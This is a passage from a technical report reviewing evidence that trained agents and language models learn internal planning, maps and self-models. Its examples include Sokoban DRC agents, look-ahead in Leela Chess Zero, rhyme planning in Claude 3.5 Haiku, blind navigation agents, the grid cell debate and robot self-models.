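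*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* similarly recommends measuring training data by the range of states, actions and rare events it covers, as well as by the number of tokens. Wider coverage has a drawback, however. In the cart experiment, the network trained on 8,000 varied environments needed more than ten observations to match the four-environment network on the environments the latter had memorised.

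## When long-horizon tasks lead agents to plan internally

An agent, unlike a network trained only to predict, chooses between actions, and it could use a dynamics model to predict the result of each one. The goal-depth theorem does not establish whether agents do this, and much of the evidence that some do comes from a puzzle game.

### Why Sokoban rewards looking ahead

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there. If the corner isn't a target, the level has usually become unsolvable.

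Bush and colleagues hand-built some levels that isolate the problem. In these levels, a corridor has a single entrance, with a box and a target at the far end. Another target is on the entrance square, and the agent starts next to a box that it could push straight onto it. That push earns a point immediately, but it also seals the corridor and loses the level. The agent has to push the box aside and enter the corridor before covering the entrance target.

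The agent gets 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and it pays a small cost for each step. Training also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step. If the finishing bonus is 30 steps away, which is a typical solution length, it counts as

$$10 \times 0.97^{30} \approx 4.0.$$

That is well above the one point for the greedy push. A bonus 76 steps away counts for slightly less than one point. The reward therefore encourages the agent to look dozens of steps ahead, but gives it much less reason to look hundreds of steps ahead.

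### An agent with time to compute

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a model-free agent for such puzzles. Its memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the squares around it. In the standard version, three layers run three times before every move, for a total of nine sequential steps of computation. The memory then carries over to the next move.

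After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99% of new levels. An agent with a built-in component for simulating the future solved 84%, and a network whose structure mirrors a planning algorithm solved 56%. DRC also solved about 5% more of a harder set of levels when it had to stand still for the first few steps, even though it saw nothing new during them.

Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour, so their results left open whether DRC formed plans or had learned elaborate rules of thumb that worked better with more processing.

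### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and examined its internals. For each square of the board, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". They got the correct answers by letting each game run to its end.

Linear probes could read the answers from the agent's memory of that one square. The probes on the second layer had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 for the four push directions. (An F1 score accounts for both missed pushes and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) A single square of the raw board contains almost no useful information for a probe, so the fairer comparison gives both probes a patch of 3 × 3 squares. With these patches, the probes scored 0.93 to 0.94 on the memory and 0.40 to 0.42 on the board.

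The decoded directions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent stores these routes by place rather than by time. Probes trained to predict its action a given number of steps ahead, such as five, did only a little better than probes on the raw board.

The way the routes developed is more informative than the agent's predictability, because an agent with a fixed routine would be predictable too. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and some changed course when the obvious route was blocked. When the team added a wall mid-game, the arrows moved to a route around it. When the team removed a wall, which opened a shortcut, the arrows moved only sometimes.

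The corridor levels test this more exactly. If a route grows backward from the far end a few squares at a time, it should take longer to reach the entrance of a longer corridor, and until it does, the agent has no reason to avoid sealing the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels with 2-square corridors with no extra time. It needed two steps of standing still to do the same with 10-square corridors, and three with 14-square corridors.

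Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's "never" direction to the agent's memory of the squares on the short route. They also added an arrow at the start of the long route. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer was edited, compared with about 30% when the team added random vectors of similar size. Similar edits to the route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

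Another experiment suggests that such edits do more than dictate the agent's next moves. The team took 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without extra time, and added a single arrow meaning that the agent would step into the corridor. The arrow did not specify what to do with the box in front of the entrance, but when the team added it to the second layer, the agent usually pushed the box out of the way and solved the level. Some part of the network must have detected that sealing the corridor conflicted with walking down it.

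The plans appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues tested the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. The probes became accurate over the same period that the agent began to benefit from standing still.

### Fifty steps ahead, and walking in circles

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC agent for much longer, about two billion steps, and studied it on difficult standard levels. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened.

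Editing was harder on these levels. Edits to the direction of a push worked 49% of the time. At least one of the three alternative directions worked 82% of the time, and edits that would have trapped the box often failed. The network may have been rejecting a bad plan. Taufeeque and colleagues raise another possible explanation, that the edit changed one square while the rest of the old plan stayed in memory and contradicted it.

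They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. Each step costs points, so training ought to remove this habit unless it has some benefit. The benefit seems to be time to compute:

- Most circles began within the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push does most damage.
- Plans were worse than usual when a circle began. The probe's F1 score was 51%, compared with 68% at the same stage of other games.
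- Plans then improved about 60% faster per step than they did outside circles.
- Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

The original agent had no way to wait, so the team trained new versions with a waiting action that carried a smaller penalty than a move. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agents waited instead of walking in circles, but the total number of steps spent on the two stayed about the same. Training therefore selected for delay when the plan was unfinished, though nobody had designed the agent to decide how long to think.

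### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced how the same network computes its plans. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers the size of the board. In 59 of them, the "path channels", the numbers represent future movement. For example, if a square is active in a "box moves right" channel, a box on that square will go right.

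In a test of this, wiping what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 58%. Wiping the 37 other channels lowered it by 11%, while wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41%.

The agent starts building a route with filters that detect boxes and targets and activate a few squares beside them. Small sets of weights called "plan extension kernels" then lengthen these short segments. In a "right" channel, one kernel spreads activation from each active square to the next square on the right, and another works backward from the target. Weaker kernels link channels for different directions, such as "right" and "down", so that a route can turn when it can't go straight.

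Walls produce negative activation. The same kernels carry it back along the route and erase the last few steps, so that another route can replace it. When two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, but one faded within two steps. After the team cut the suppressing connections, both routes stayed active.

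The kernels encode which square a box reaches when it moves in a given direction, which is part of a dynamics model. Their evaluation of routes is cruder, since nothing in the path channels represents a route's length, even though the agent loses points for every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner, and the team could make the agent take the longer one by exploiting this.

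Whether this counts as search depends on how much evaluation the word requires. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not search, because they had found no representation of each plan's value and the benefit of extra time did not track the number of positions that a standard search program had to examine. The mechanism they described in 2025 is closer to search, because it develops competing routes, prunes bad ones and selects one.

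The 2025 paper goes further and describes the agent as a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that pursues its own goal through internal reasoning. The evidence supports this in a narrow sense. The network does work towards getting boxes onto targets, but that goal is spread through weights specific to Sokoban, and there is no evidence that the agent could plan for a different goal.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

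Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search program. The network takes one position as input, passes it once through 15 layers and outputs a probability for each move. Even so, it plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

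In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4. To test this in such puzzles, the team made a small change to the board that altered the best move, then copied the network's activations for a single square from the altered board into its run on the original one.

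Copying the square where White's second move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by an average of 1.88, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Copying the most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%.

The team also found a single connection that often carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. Other parts of the network follow the way each piece moves. When the team stopped those parts from passing on what the piece could do after the second move, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. A simple probe predicted the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

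These results come from positions where look-ahead was most likely. The team started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. Most of these puzzles involved a sacrifice. The effects were smaller in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move.

Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play. Working out that a sacrifice leads to mate is looking ahead, but search also requires following other moves and comparing where they lead. Cruz (2025) partly fills this gap in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several lines, though this varies a great deal between positions. This does not show that the network scores the lines and picks the best.

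Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these analyses on "forgotten" puzzles, where the correct move ranks first in a middle layer but not in the last. It attributes these failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead.

Leela's training also shows that planning doesn't require a delayed reward. This version of the network learned to reproduce the results of an earlier version's searches, so its training scored it on one position at a time. The correct answer still depended on what would happen several moves later, and that seems to have been enough for the network to learn to plan.

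### Planning in language models

A language model writes one token at a time and can't take a token back, so an early choice can make a good ending harder to reach. According to Jenner and colleagues, Koyena Pal's team partly decoded upcoming tokens from a language model's activations in 2023, but did not focus on whether this information affected the current token.

Information about later tokens can also be a by-product of predicting the current one. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine distinguish two explanations for why a model has such information. In the first, which they call pre-caching, the model does extra work at one token that is useless there but helps later. In the second, which they call breadcrumbs, the features that help with the current token are also useful later.

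"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests two explanations for why a model's computation at one token helps it predict later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes information specifically for later tokens. With breadcrumbs, the information it computes to predict the next token is also useful later. Normally, an error at one token also adjusts the model's computation at earlier tokens. The paper's "myopic" training blocks this adjustment, so the model has no incentive to prepare for later tokens. If ordinary training produces much better predictions than myopic training, the model must gain a lot from preparing. Models showed clear pre-caching on an artificial task designed to need it. On ordinary text, breadcrumbs explained most of the results in a small model, although pre-caching increased with model size.

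Preparation helps in writing rhyming verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote one ending in "green". The planned word therefore influenced the words leading up to it.

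This meets much of the definition of planning, since the model represents possible endings in advance and uses one to guide its words. The evidence that it evaluates the alternatives is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations hold only for the prompt studied, whereas their account of the Sokoban network comes from its weights and applies to every level.

Later measurements suggest that planning depends on both the model and the task. Jatin Nainani and colleagues, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), found that the much smaller Gemma-2-2B completed the same kind of poem by improvising. On programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even when the problems were similar. The model already planned before it was trained to follow instructions, and that training refined its planning.

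Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen compared Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They tested, among other things, whether a model chooses "an" over "a" because it is about to write "accountant". This ability grew with model size. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead. These models are small by current standards, so the results are better evidence of the trend than of the limits of the largest systems.

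### Which features of the task matter

Several features of Sokoban could explain why agents learn to plan in it, and researchers have tested some much more directly than others.

Researchers have varied the architecture most. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a DRC agent with one layer that ran nine times per move, in another with nine layers that ran once, and in a ResNet, a plain stack of layers that keeps no memory between moves. So neither memory between moves nor repeated computation is necessary. But all these networks have a separate place in their activations for each square of the board, which makes a map of arrows easy to store. Guez and colleagues tested a recurrent network without this layout but did not look for plans inside it. It solved only 74% of levels and did no better with extra time. Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether a generic agent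 would learn to plan in a generic environment.

Experimenters have also varied the time available for computation, by making trained agents stand still and by reducing the penalty for waiting during training. The smallest DRC agent, which has one layer that runs once per move, also has a plan, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that this plan was less accurate over long distances. The ResNet can't use extra time and instead improves its plan from layer to layer within a single move. These results suggest that an agent needs enough steps of computation before it acts, which extra layers, repeated passes or waiting can all provide.

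The evidence on whether varied training levels favour planning is less direct. Guez and colleagues trained agents on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. With 10,000, the standard DRC agent's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones, and the smallest DRC agent's was 33.5 points lower. Agents trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels, perhaps because they met too few easy ones to learn from. One would expect varied levels to favour planning, as varied mazes favoured learning each maze's layout over memorising it, but these results measure only performance, and nobody in this line of work has checked whether agents trained on few levels lack internal plans.

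The role of irreversible moves is only inferred, because none of these studies ran the obvious experiment of training the same agent on a version of Sokoban in which the player can also pull boxes. The indirect evidence is good, though. In levels that the agent of Taufeeque and colleagues solved only with extra time, without it the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The agent also circles mostly at the start, before it has committed itself.

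Bush and colleagues' early results on a simplified Pac-Man offer a loose comparison. Using probes, they found little sign of a route for the whole game, but they could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. These routes often led to a pill or to a ghost that the agent could eat. The agent can retrace its steps in Pac-Man, which may reduce the need for long plans. But the ghosts' movement also makes long plans less useful, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of irreversibility.

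Horizon length has received even less attention. Both teams that examined the internals of Sokoban agents used a discount factor of 0.97 throughout. Training otherwise identical agents with lower discount factors would show whether their plans get shorter when distant rewards count for less.

### Whether heuristics could explain the same behaviour

A sceptic can accept nearly all these results and still deny that the agents plan. The plan extension kernels are local rules, much like those Othello-GPT uses to compute the board state. Each one spreads activation to a neighbouring square, and none represents the whole puzzle. The agent also fails in ways one would expect from rules of thumb. By default it seals long corridors, and it can overlook a newly opened shortcut. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their network to larger boards and tested it on simple zigzag levels. It solved levels up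 to 15 × 15 but failed on anything larger, however long it had to compute.

But a rule that maps a position to a move differs from a rule that extends or erases part of a possible route. An agent with many rules of the first kind could play well, but it would choose the same move however long it stood still. Such rules would also make it hard to explain why the time needed grows with the length of a corridor, or why an arrow pointing into the corridor makes the agent move a box that the arrow doesn't refer to. Rules that extend or erase parts of a route predict both. They also explain why Taufeeque and colleagues could get the agent to solve a 40 × 40 level, far larger than any in its training, by making the plan extension kernels 1.4 times as strong.

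The heuristic explanation is harder to rule out for chess and language. The experiments on Leela show that information about a later move affects the current one in selected puzzles, but not how the network computes that information or how often it does so in ordinary play. In language models, the "rabbit" feature could come from a learned association between sounds, with no comparison of possible lines. A test like the one with corridors would help. If a model plans, it should need more layers or tokens when early choices depend on more distant consequences, and blocking that extra computation should bring back the greedy mistake.

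## When agents come to represent their own position, body and effects

An agent that acts in the world may need facts about itself, such as where it is or what its last action did. Nayebi's bound on how often a capable agent's memory can confuse situations concerns hidden features of an environment, but the same argument applies to hidden features of the agent. It is therefore reasonable to infer that training favours tracking a fact about the agent when the best action depends on it and the current observation does not show it, though this inference is not part of the theorem.

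### A delivery robot with a hidden battery level

Suppose a delivery robot returns to a depot after each trip and must either take the next parcel at once or recharge first. The depot looks the same whether the robot's battery is full or nearly empty. The chance that the next parcel arrives on time is:

| Battery | Leave at once | Recharge first |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.6 |

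For simplicity, this example assumes that the battery is low on half of the robot's returns, whatever the robot did earlier. A robot that always leaves at once delivers 55% of its parcels on time, and one that always recharges delivers 60%. No rule based only on the view of the depot can do better than 60%. A robot that leaves when its battery is high and recharges when it is low delivers 75% on time, so training that rewards on-time deliveries favours networks that keep track of the battery. A running total of motor use would be enough memory for this.

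A battery gauge would make this memory unnecessary, because the rule "recharge when the reading is low" also achieves 75%.

Even without a gauge, a robot may gain little from tracking its battery. If the battery is low on only 5% of returns, a robot that always leaves at once delivers 86.5% of parcels on time, compared with 88.5% for one that tracks its charge. If recharging takes a few seconds and never makes a parcel late, the robot can recharge on every return instead of tracking its charge.

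### What blind agents remember about their journeys

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate virtual copies of real houses without a camera or a sense of touch. The agent receives a target's coordinates, and a sensor reports the agent's position and heading, all relative to its starting point. It can move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. Its memory is an ordinary LSTM, without the board-like layout that may have helped the Sokoban agents. Training rewards it for getting closer to the target and for stopping there.

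In houses it had never visited, the agent reached the target 95% of the time. Its average path efficiency was 63%, where 100% means always taking the shortest route. A simple hand-written program that heads for the target and follows any wall it meets had a path efficiency of only 46%, even when it was told the better way to turn at each wall. With its memory removed, the trained agent almost never succeeded.

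In this task, the agent reads its position directly from a sensor, as it reads its charge from the battery gauge. The locations of the walls and the places it has already visited are hidden.

Wijmans and colleagues trained separate networks to decode these facts from the agent's memory. One predicted which parts of the floor near the agent's path were free to walk on. Its predictions overlapped the true floor plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when it used the memory of an untrained agent led along the same path. Another estimated where the agent had been 100 steps earlier, with an average error of 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when it used a memory from an unrelated journey. The estimates were worse for detours that had led nowhere, which suggests that the agent mostly kept what would help it reach the target.

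These decoders had several layers, so they could have done some of the computation themselves. As a more practical test, the team waited until an agent reached its target, then copied its final memory into a second agent placed at the original starting point. The second agent had the same sensors and design, but the team had trained it to start with another agent's memory. Its path efficiency was 85%.

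The proper baseline is second agents that started with an empty memory or an untrained agent's memory, which scored about 13 points lower. The transplanted memory was equally useful for the journey back to the start. Second agents with the transplanted memory skipped the first agent's detours and sometimes took shortcuts across floor the first agent had never crossed, such as the diagonal of a room.

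The second agent was trained to use the transplanted memory, so its success shows that the memory contains usable information about the house, but not that the first agent used this information as a map. The first agent did depend on a long history. When the team limited its memory to the most recent steps, it performed better as the limit increased, up to about 1,000 steps.

In a further experiment, the team switched off the second agent's position sensor, leaving it only the transplanted memory and a record of its last action. It still often completed journeys of up to about 5 metres, so it must have kept some track of its movements, including any that a wall had blocked. The experiment measured only whether the agents arrived, so it doesn't show how they represented their position. Wijmans and colleagues also cite a 2018 study in which Jake Bruce's team found that networks trained to navigate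 a single environment learned to locate themselves in it. In both cases, the training rewarded navigation, and nobody trained the network to report its position.

The demand for memory depends on the task. Agents trained in one house with a fixed coordinate system learned almost perfect routes and didn't follow walls. Because the walls never changed, the position sensor gave the agents all the information they needed. These agents failed completely in any other house.

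The second variation gave agents a depth camera, which shows how far away the walls are. The results were inconclusive. On one measure, the floor plan was slightly easier to decode from an untrained agent's memory than from a trained agent's (42.9% against 40.1%), but on another, decoding worked better from the trained agent's memory (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that agents learn to build maps only when the task has no easier solution. That would fit the example of the battery gauge, since an agent that can see a wall has less need to remember it. However, the sighted agents might have stored a sparser map that this decoder couldn't read.

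### The dispute over grid cells

Some researchers make the stronger claim that tracking its own movement leads a network to represent position in one particular way. Mammals have neurons called grid cells, which become active when the animal is at any corner of an imaginary triangular lattice on the floor. Researchers trained recurrent networks on *path integration*, the task of working out one's position by adding up one's movements, and looked for units that behaved like grid cells.

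In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a 100-unit network to output a simulated animal's coordinates from its speed and direction. Some units developed grid-like patterns of activity, and others responded near walls or in parallel bands. The match with the brain was imperfect, since networks trained in square rooms tended to form rectangular grids with only a few repeats. The same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues reported in *Nature* that grid-like patterns emerge in a "generic network trained to path integrate". Sorscher, Mel and colleagues later reported in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that networks whose units can't have negative activity develop the hexagonal pattern found in animals.

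If learning path integration were enough to produce grid cells, that might explain why brains have them. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings. They counted a network as successful at path integration if its average error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a lenient threshold. Most networks learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units.

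Whether grids formed depended mainly on how the network had to report its position. They did not form when the network output ordinary coordinates, or when it had many output units that each responded most strongly at one place, with a simple bell-shaped fall-off around it. Grids appeared when each output had a positive centre surrounded by a ring of suppression, but only for certain widths. Real place cells, the neurons these outputs are meant to imitate, respond over areas of different sizes and often at several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the outputs this variety, the networks still tracked position accurately but the grids disappeared.

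The theory of Sorscher and colleagues helps to explain why the ring matters. In this theory, the correlations between the outputs determine which spatial patterns grow during training. In a simplified version with one spatial dimension, the correlations have the shape of a narrow positive bump minus a wider one. The strength with which training favours a pattern that repeats every $2\pi/k$ units of distance is then proportional to

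$$\tilde f(k) = \alpha_E\sigma_E\, e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - \alpha_I\sigma_I\, e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2},$$

where $\alpha_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the height and width of the positive bump, and $\alpha_I$ and $\sigma_I$ are those of the wider one. Without the wider bump, the strength is greatest at $k=0$, which corresponds to no repetition at all. Now suppose the positive bump has a height and width of 1, and the wider one has a height of 0.5 and a width of 2. The strength is then zero at $k=0$ and greatest at $k \approx 0.96$, so the favoured pattern repeats about every 6.5 units. Doubling both widths doubles this spacing.

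In the experiments, too, the width of the outputs set the spacing of the grids. Each network generally learned only one spacing, whereas an animal's grid cells have several. Networks also did not always learn a repeating pattern when the theory predicted one. In a search of 1,086 networks whose outputs should have favoured grids, only one matched the best results. Two others with the same settings but different random starting values did not.

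Sorscher's group replied that their theory already covered these findings, and released new code in which simple bell-shaped outputs produced lattices. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) examined that code in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. It used a more complicated network and randomly switched off half of the units in one layer during training. The lattices were square, and they vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues switched off fewer units, although the network tracked position just as well. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that Sorscher's group had obtained grid-like units by training networks on the same centre-and-ring outputs without giving them any information about movement.

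This last result is hard to reconcile with the claim that path integration produces the grids. The evidence favours Schaeffer and colleagues' view that the designers' choice of outputs produced them, though it leaves open whether a richer task would produce grid cells. Schaeffer's group suggests adding demands such as covering very large spaces with few neurons and correcting errors in the neural code.

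All of these networks represented position because their designers trained them to output it. Only the grid pattern was thought to have emerged without being trained for, but it also came mostly from the outputs the networks were trained to produce. A task can require a network to keep track of a fact without determining how individual units encode it.

### Telling one's own effects from outside events

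The blind agents also had to recognize when their own actions had failed. They could find walls only by bumping into them, and they had no collision sensor. An agent can detect a collision by comparing what it tried to do with what happened. If it tries to move forward 25 cm and its position barely changes, something is in the way.

Wijmans and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell from the agent's memory whether its last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). Ten of the 3,072 numbers in the memory were enough for 96% accuracy. The same ten also distinguished unobstructed forward moves from turns. The team did not report a matching probe on the raw sensor readings, but a linear probe would struggle to calculate the distance an agent has moved from its coordinates, because that distance isn't a weighted sum of them. The agents developed this representation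 of their own effects without being trained to report collisions. Their habit of following walls suggests that they use it, although the team did not test this by editing those ten numbers.

Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, studied the difference between self-caused and outside changes in a much smaller system. A recurrent network with 192 units and fewer than 100,000 parameters predicts a signal made of several noisy waves. In the causal group, the network also produces an action from its internal state, and this action is added to one channel of the signal. In the control group, random noise with the same average, spread and persistence replaces the action, so both groups receive similar disturbances but only networks in the causal group produce their own.

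In the first test, Ye disconnected the action after training. The causal network recovered to 74.8% of its earlier prediction accuracy, compared with 57.2% for the control. Ye takes this as a sign that the causal network had implicitly learned which changes it caused. But an action computed from a network's own state is easier for that network to predict than outside noise, even if the two have the same overall statistics. The networks may have responded to this difference in predictability, so a better control would be an outside source that the network could predict equally well.

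The second test used a variable obviously related to the self, whether the network is currently acting. A gate switched the action on and off, and each action affected the signal two steps later. An extra training signal trained both groups to represent whether the gate was open, and they reached 95.3% and 91.9% accuracy. Ye then removed the extra signal and ran the networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was still 94.9% in the causal group but fell to 53.9%, close to chance, in the control group.

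Ye concludes that networks keep a self-representation only while it is useful for prediction. However, all the parameters were frozen during those 5,000 steps, so training could not have preserved or removed the representation based on its usefulness. The drop in the control group must have come from changes in its inputs or internal state. To test Ye's conclusion, one could keep training both groups on prediction alone and see whether the representation fades only in the control group.

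The extra signal also means this self-model was trained directly. In a network without the signal, a probe was only 70% accurate at identifying whether the network was acting. Ye attributes even that accuracy to the action's visible effect on the current input.

Once an action was over, the network kept little trace of it. Ye tried to train the network to represent that it had acted within the last 50 steps, but a probe detected only 12.3% of these periods. Adding an input that recorded the network's recent activity,

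$$\tau_t = 0.95\,\tau_{t-1} + 0.05\,|a_t|,$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, raised this to 56.5%. Ye compares this input to proprioception, the sense of one's own body, and argues that a network needs such a channel to turn implicit knowledge of its actions into an explicit representation.

The battery example suggests a simpler explanation. Fifty steps after an action ends, the recorded activity is still at about 8% of its earlier level ($0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$), so the input itself largely shows whether the network acted recently. In this version of the task, actions also took effect immediately, so predicting the signal did not require the network to remember an action after it had ended. The failure may therefore reflect what the task rewarded as much as any limit of the architecture. Ye also blocked errors from passing back through time along the action pathway during training,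 which makes it harder for a network to learn to store information.

Another of Ye's results shows that representing actions helps prediction only when the actions vary. Ye compared two predictors, only one of which received the network's action as input. When the actions varied, that predictor had 84% less error than the other. Ye then trained the network to choose actions that would maximize this advantage, but the network settled on a nearly constant action. The advantage disappeared because the other predictor could treat a constant push as part of the environment.

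Generalising far from such a small system would be unwise. The signal was artificial, attempts to extend the approach to movement on a two-dimensional grid failed, and most of the results come from a single random seed. The collision-detecting units are better evidence that an ordinary task can lead an agent to represent its own effects, because they appeared in a network trained only to reach its target.

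### Models of a robot's body

Roboticists use "self-model" for a model that predicts what a motor command will do to a robot's limbs. The robot's joint sensors measure only the limbs' present angles. In this report's terms, a self-model is a dynamics model of the robot's own body. Designers have usually built or trained such models on purpose. In 2006, for example, Josh Bongard's team developed an algorithm that let a four-legged robot work out a physical model of its own body and use it to find a way of walking. Their method relied on a simulator that already contained the laws of physics. Other researchers have used self-models to help robots recover from damage such as the loss of a leg.

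In *On the origins of self-modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) asked when a self-model is worth having. They let a simulated robot move at random and trained a network on the results to predict the robot's next state from its current state and motor commands. A reinforcement-learning agent then learned to walk entirely inside this self-model. For comparison, the team trained the same kind of agent directly in the original simulation for an equal number of steps.

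They repeated this with six robots that had different numbers of *degrees of freedom*, the independent ways in which the joints can move. With only 1,000 recorded states, the self-model's advantage grew roughly linearly with the number of degrees of freedom ($R^2 = 0.90$). They also tried both methods on a real four-legged robot with 12 degrees of freedom, using 6,000 recorded states, and reported a 3,000% improvement from the self-model.

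That percentage is so large partly because the directly trained robot never managed to walk forward. A few thousand steps are too few for direct reinforcement learning to work on a complicated body. Six robots are also a small sample, and they differ in shape and balance as well as in degrees of freedom. The experiment is good evidence that a self-model helps when data are scarce, but weaker evidence for a precise relationship between that benefit and the body's complexity.

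Kwiatkowski and colleagues argue that a self-model should also be more useful to an agent with many tasks. Direct reinforcement learning mixes what an agent knows about its body with what it knows about its task. An animal with a simple body and a few fixed habits can manage with this, but one with many joints and many tasks would have to relearn how its body works for each task.

A robot that learns about its body once can learn several tasks in fewer movements than one that relearns its body for each task. Suppose a robot needs 1,000 movements to learn about its body and another 100 to learn each task. Ten tasks take 11,000 movements if it relearns its body every time, but 2,000 if it learns about its body once. With only one task, both methods take 1,100 movements. The difference grows with the number of tasks and the number of movements needed to learn the body.

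The experiments only partly support this argument. After learning to walk, the simulated robot reused its self-model to learn to jump, without new recordings of its movements. But the team tested only these two tasks and did not measure how the advantage changes as tasks are added. The self-model also reflected the robot's surroundings, because how a leg moves the robot depends on the ground as well as on the leg.

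These robots had self-models because their designers trained them to predict their own movements, much as other researchers have trained networks to predict their own activations. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not look for a model of the body inside the directly trained agents, so their results show why training might favour such a model, but not that agents develop one without being trained to.

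If the memory argument is right, an agent whose body varies during training, and whose sensors don't report the changes, is the most likely to model its body without being trained to. A robot that always has the same legs can learn habits that rely on their length, just as the agents trained in a single house learned habits that relied on its walls. If the robot's legs or load change between sessions, it has to infer the change from how its body responds to commands. The networks that Wang and colleagues trained on widely varied carts and poles probably did something similar, but they predicted the cart's motion without controlling it. The experiment also measured only how accurate their predictions were, so it doesn't show whether an agent controlling such a body would represent its length or weight.

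## When dealing with other agents calls for models of them and of oneself

Other agents are part of an agent's environment, so tracking hidden facts about them can be useful for the same reason that it is useful for a robot to track its battery. But other agents can also respond to an agent's habits, which may give it a reason to track facts about itself.

Matching pennies is a very simple game in which both things happen. Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails at the same moment. Ann wins 1 point from Ben if the coins match and loses 1 point to him if they differ. If Ann plays heads with probability $p$ and Ben with probability $q$, her average gain per round is

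$$(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

If Ben plays fifty-fifty, this is zero whatever Ann does, so no model of Ben can help her. If he plays heads 70% of the time, she can gain 0.4 a round by always playing heads. Now suppose instead that Ann plays heads 70% of the time and Ben can predict her. He will always play tails, and her habit will lose her 0.4 a round. Training would then favour either tracking the habit to correct it or removing it by playing fifty-fifty.

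Ann doesn't need a model of a Ben who always favours heads, because training can fix her choice as heads. Suppose instead that half of her opponents play heads 70% of the time and half play tails 70% of the time. Any fixed choice then gains her an average of zero. If she copies what her opponent did in the first round, she gains an average of 0.16 in the second. If she follows the majority of nine earlier choices, she gains an average of 0.32.

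A task rewards models of other agents when those agents vary, behave predictably and affect the payoff in a way that changes the best action. It rewards *inferring* what they are like only if the input doesn't already show it. If an agent wore a badge reading "prefers tails", the system could read that preference directly, just as it could read a charge level from a battery gauge.

### Poker and Stratego without models of individual opponents

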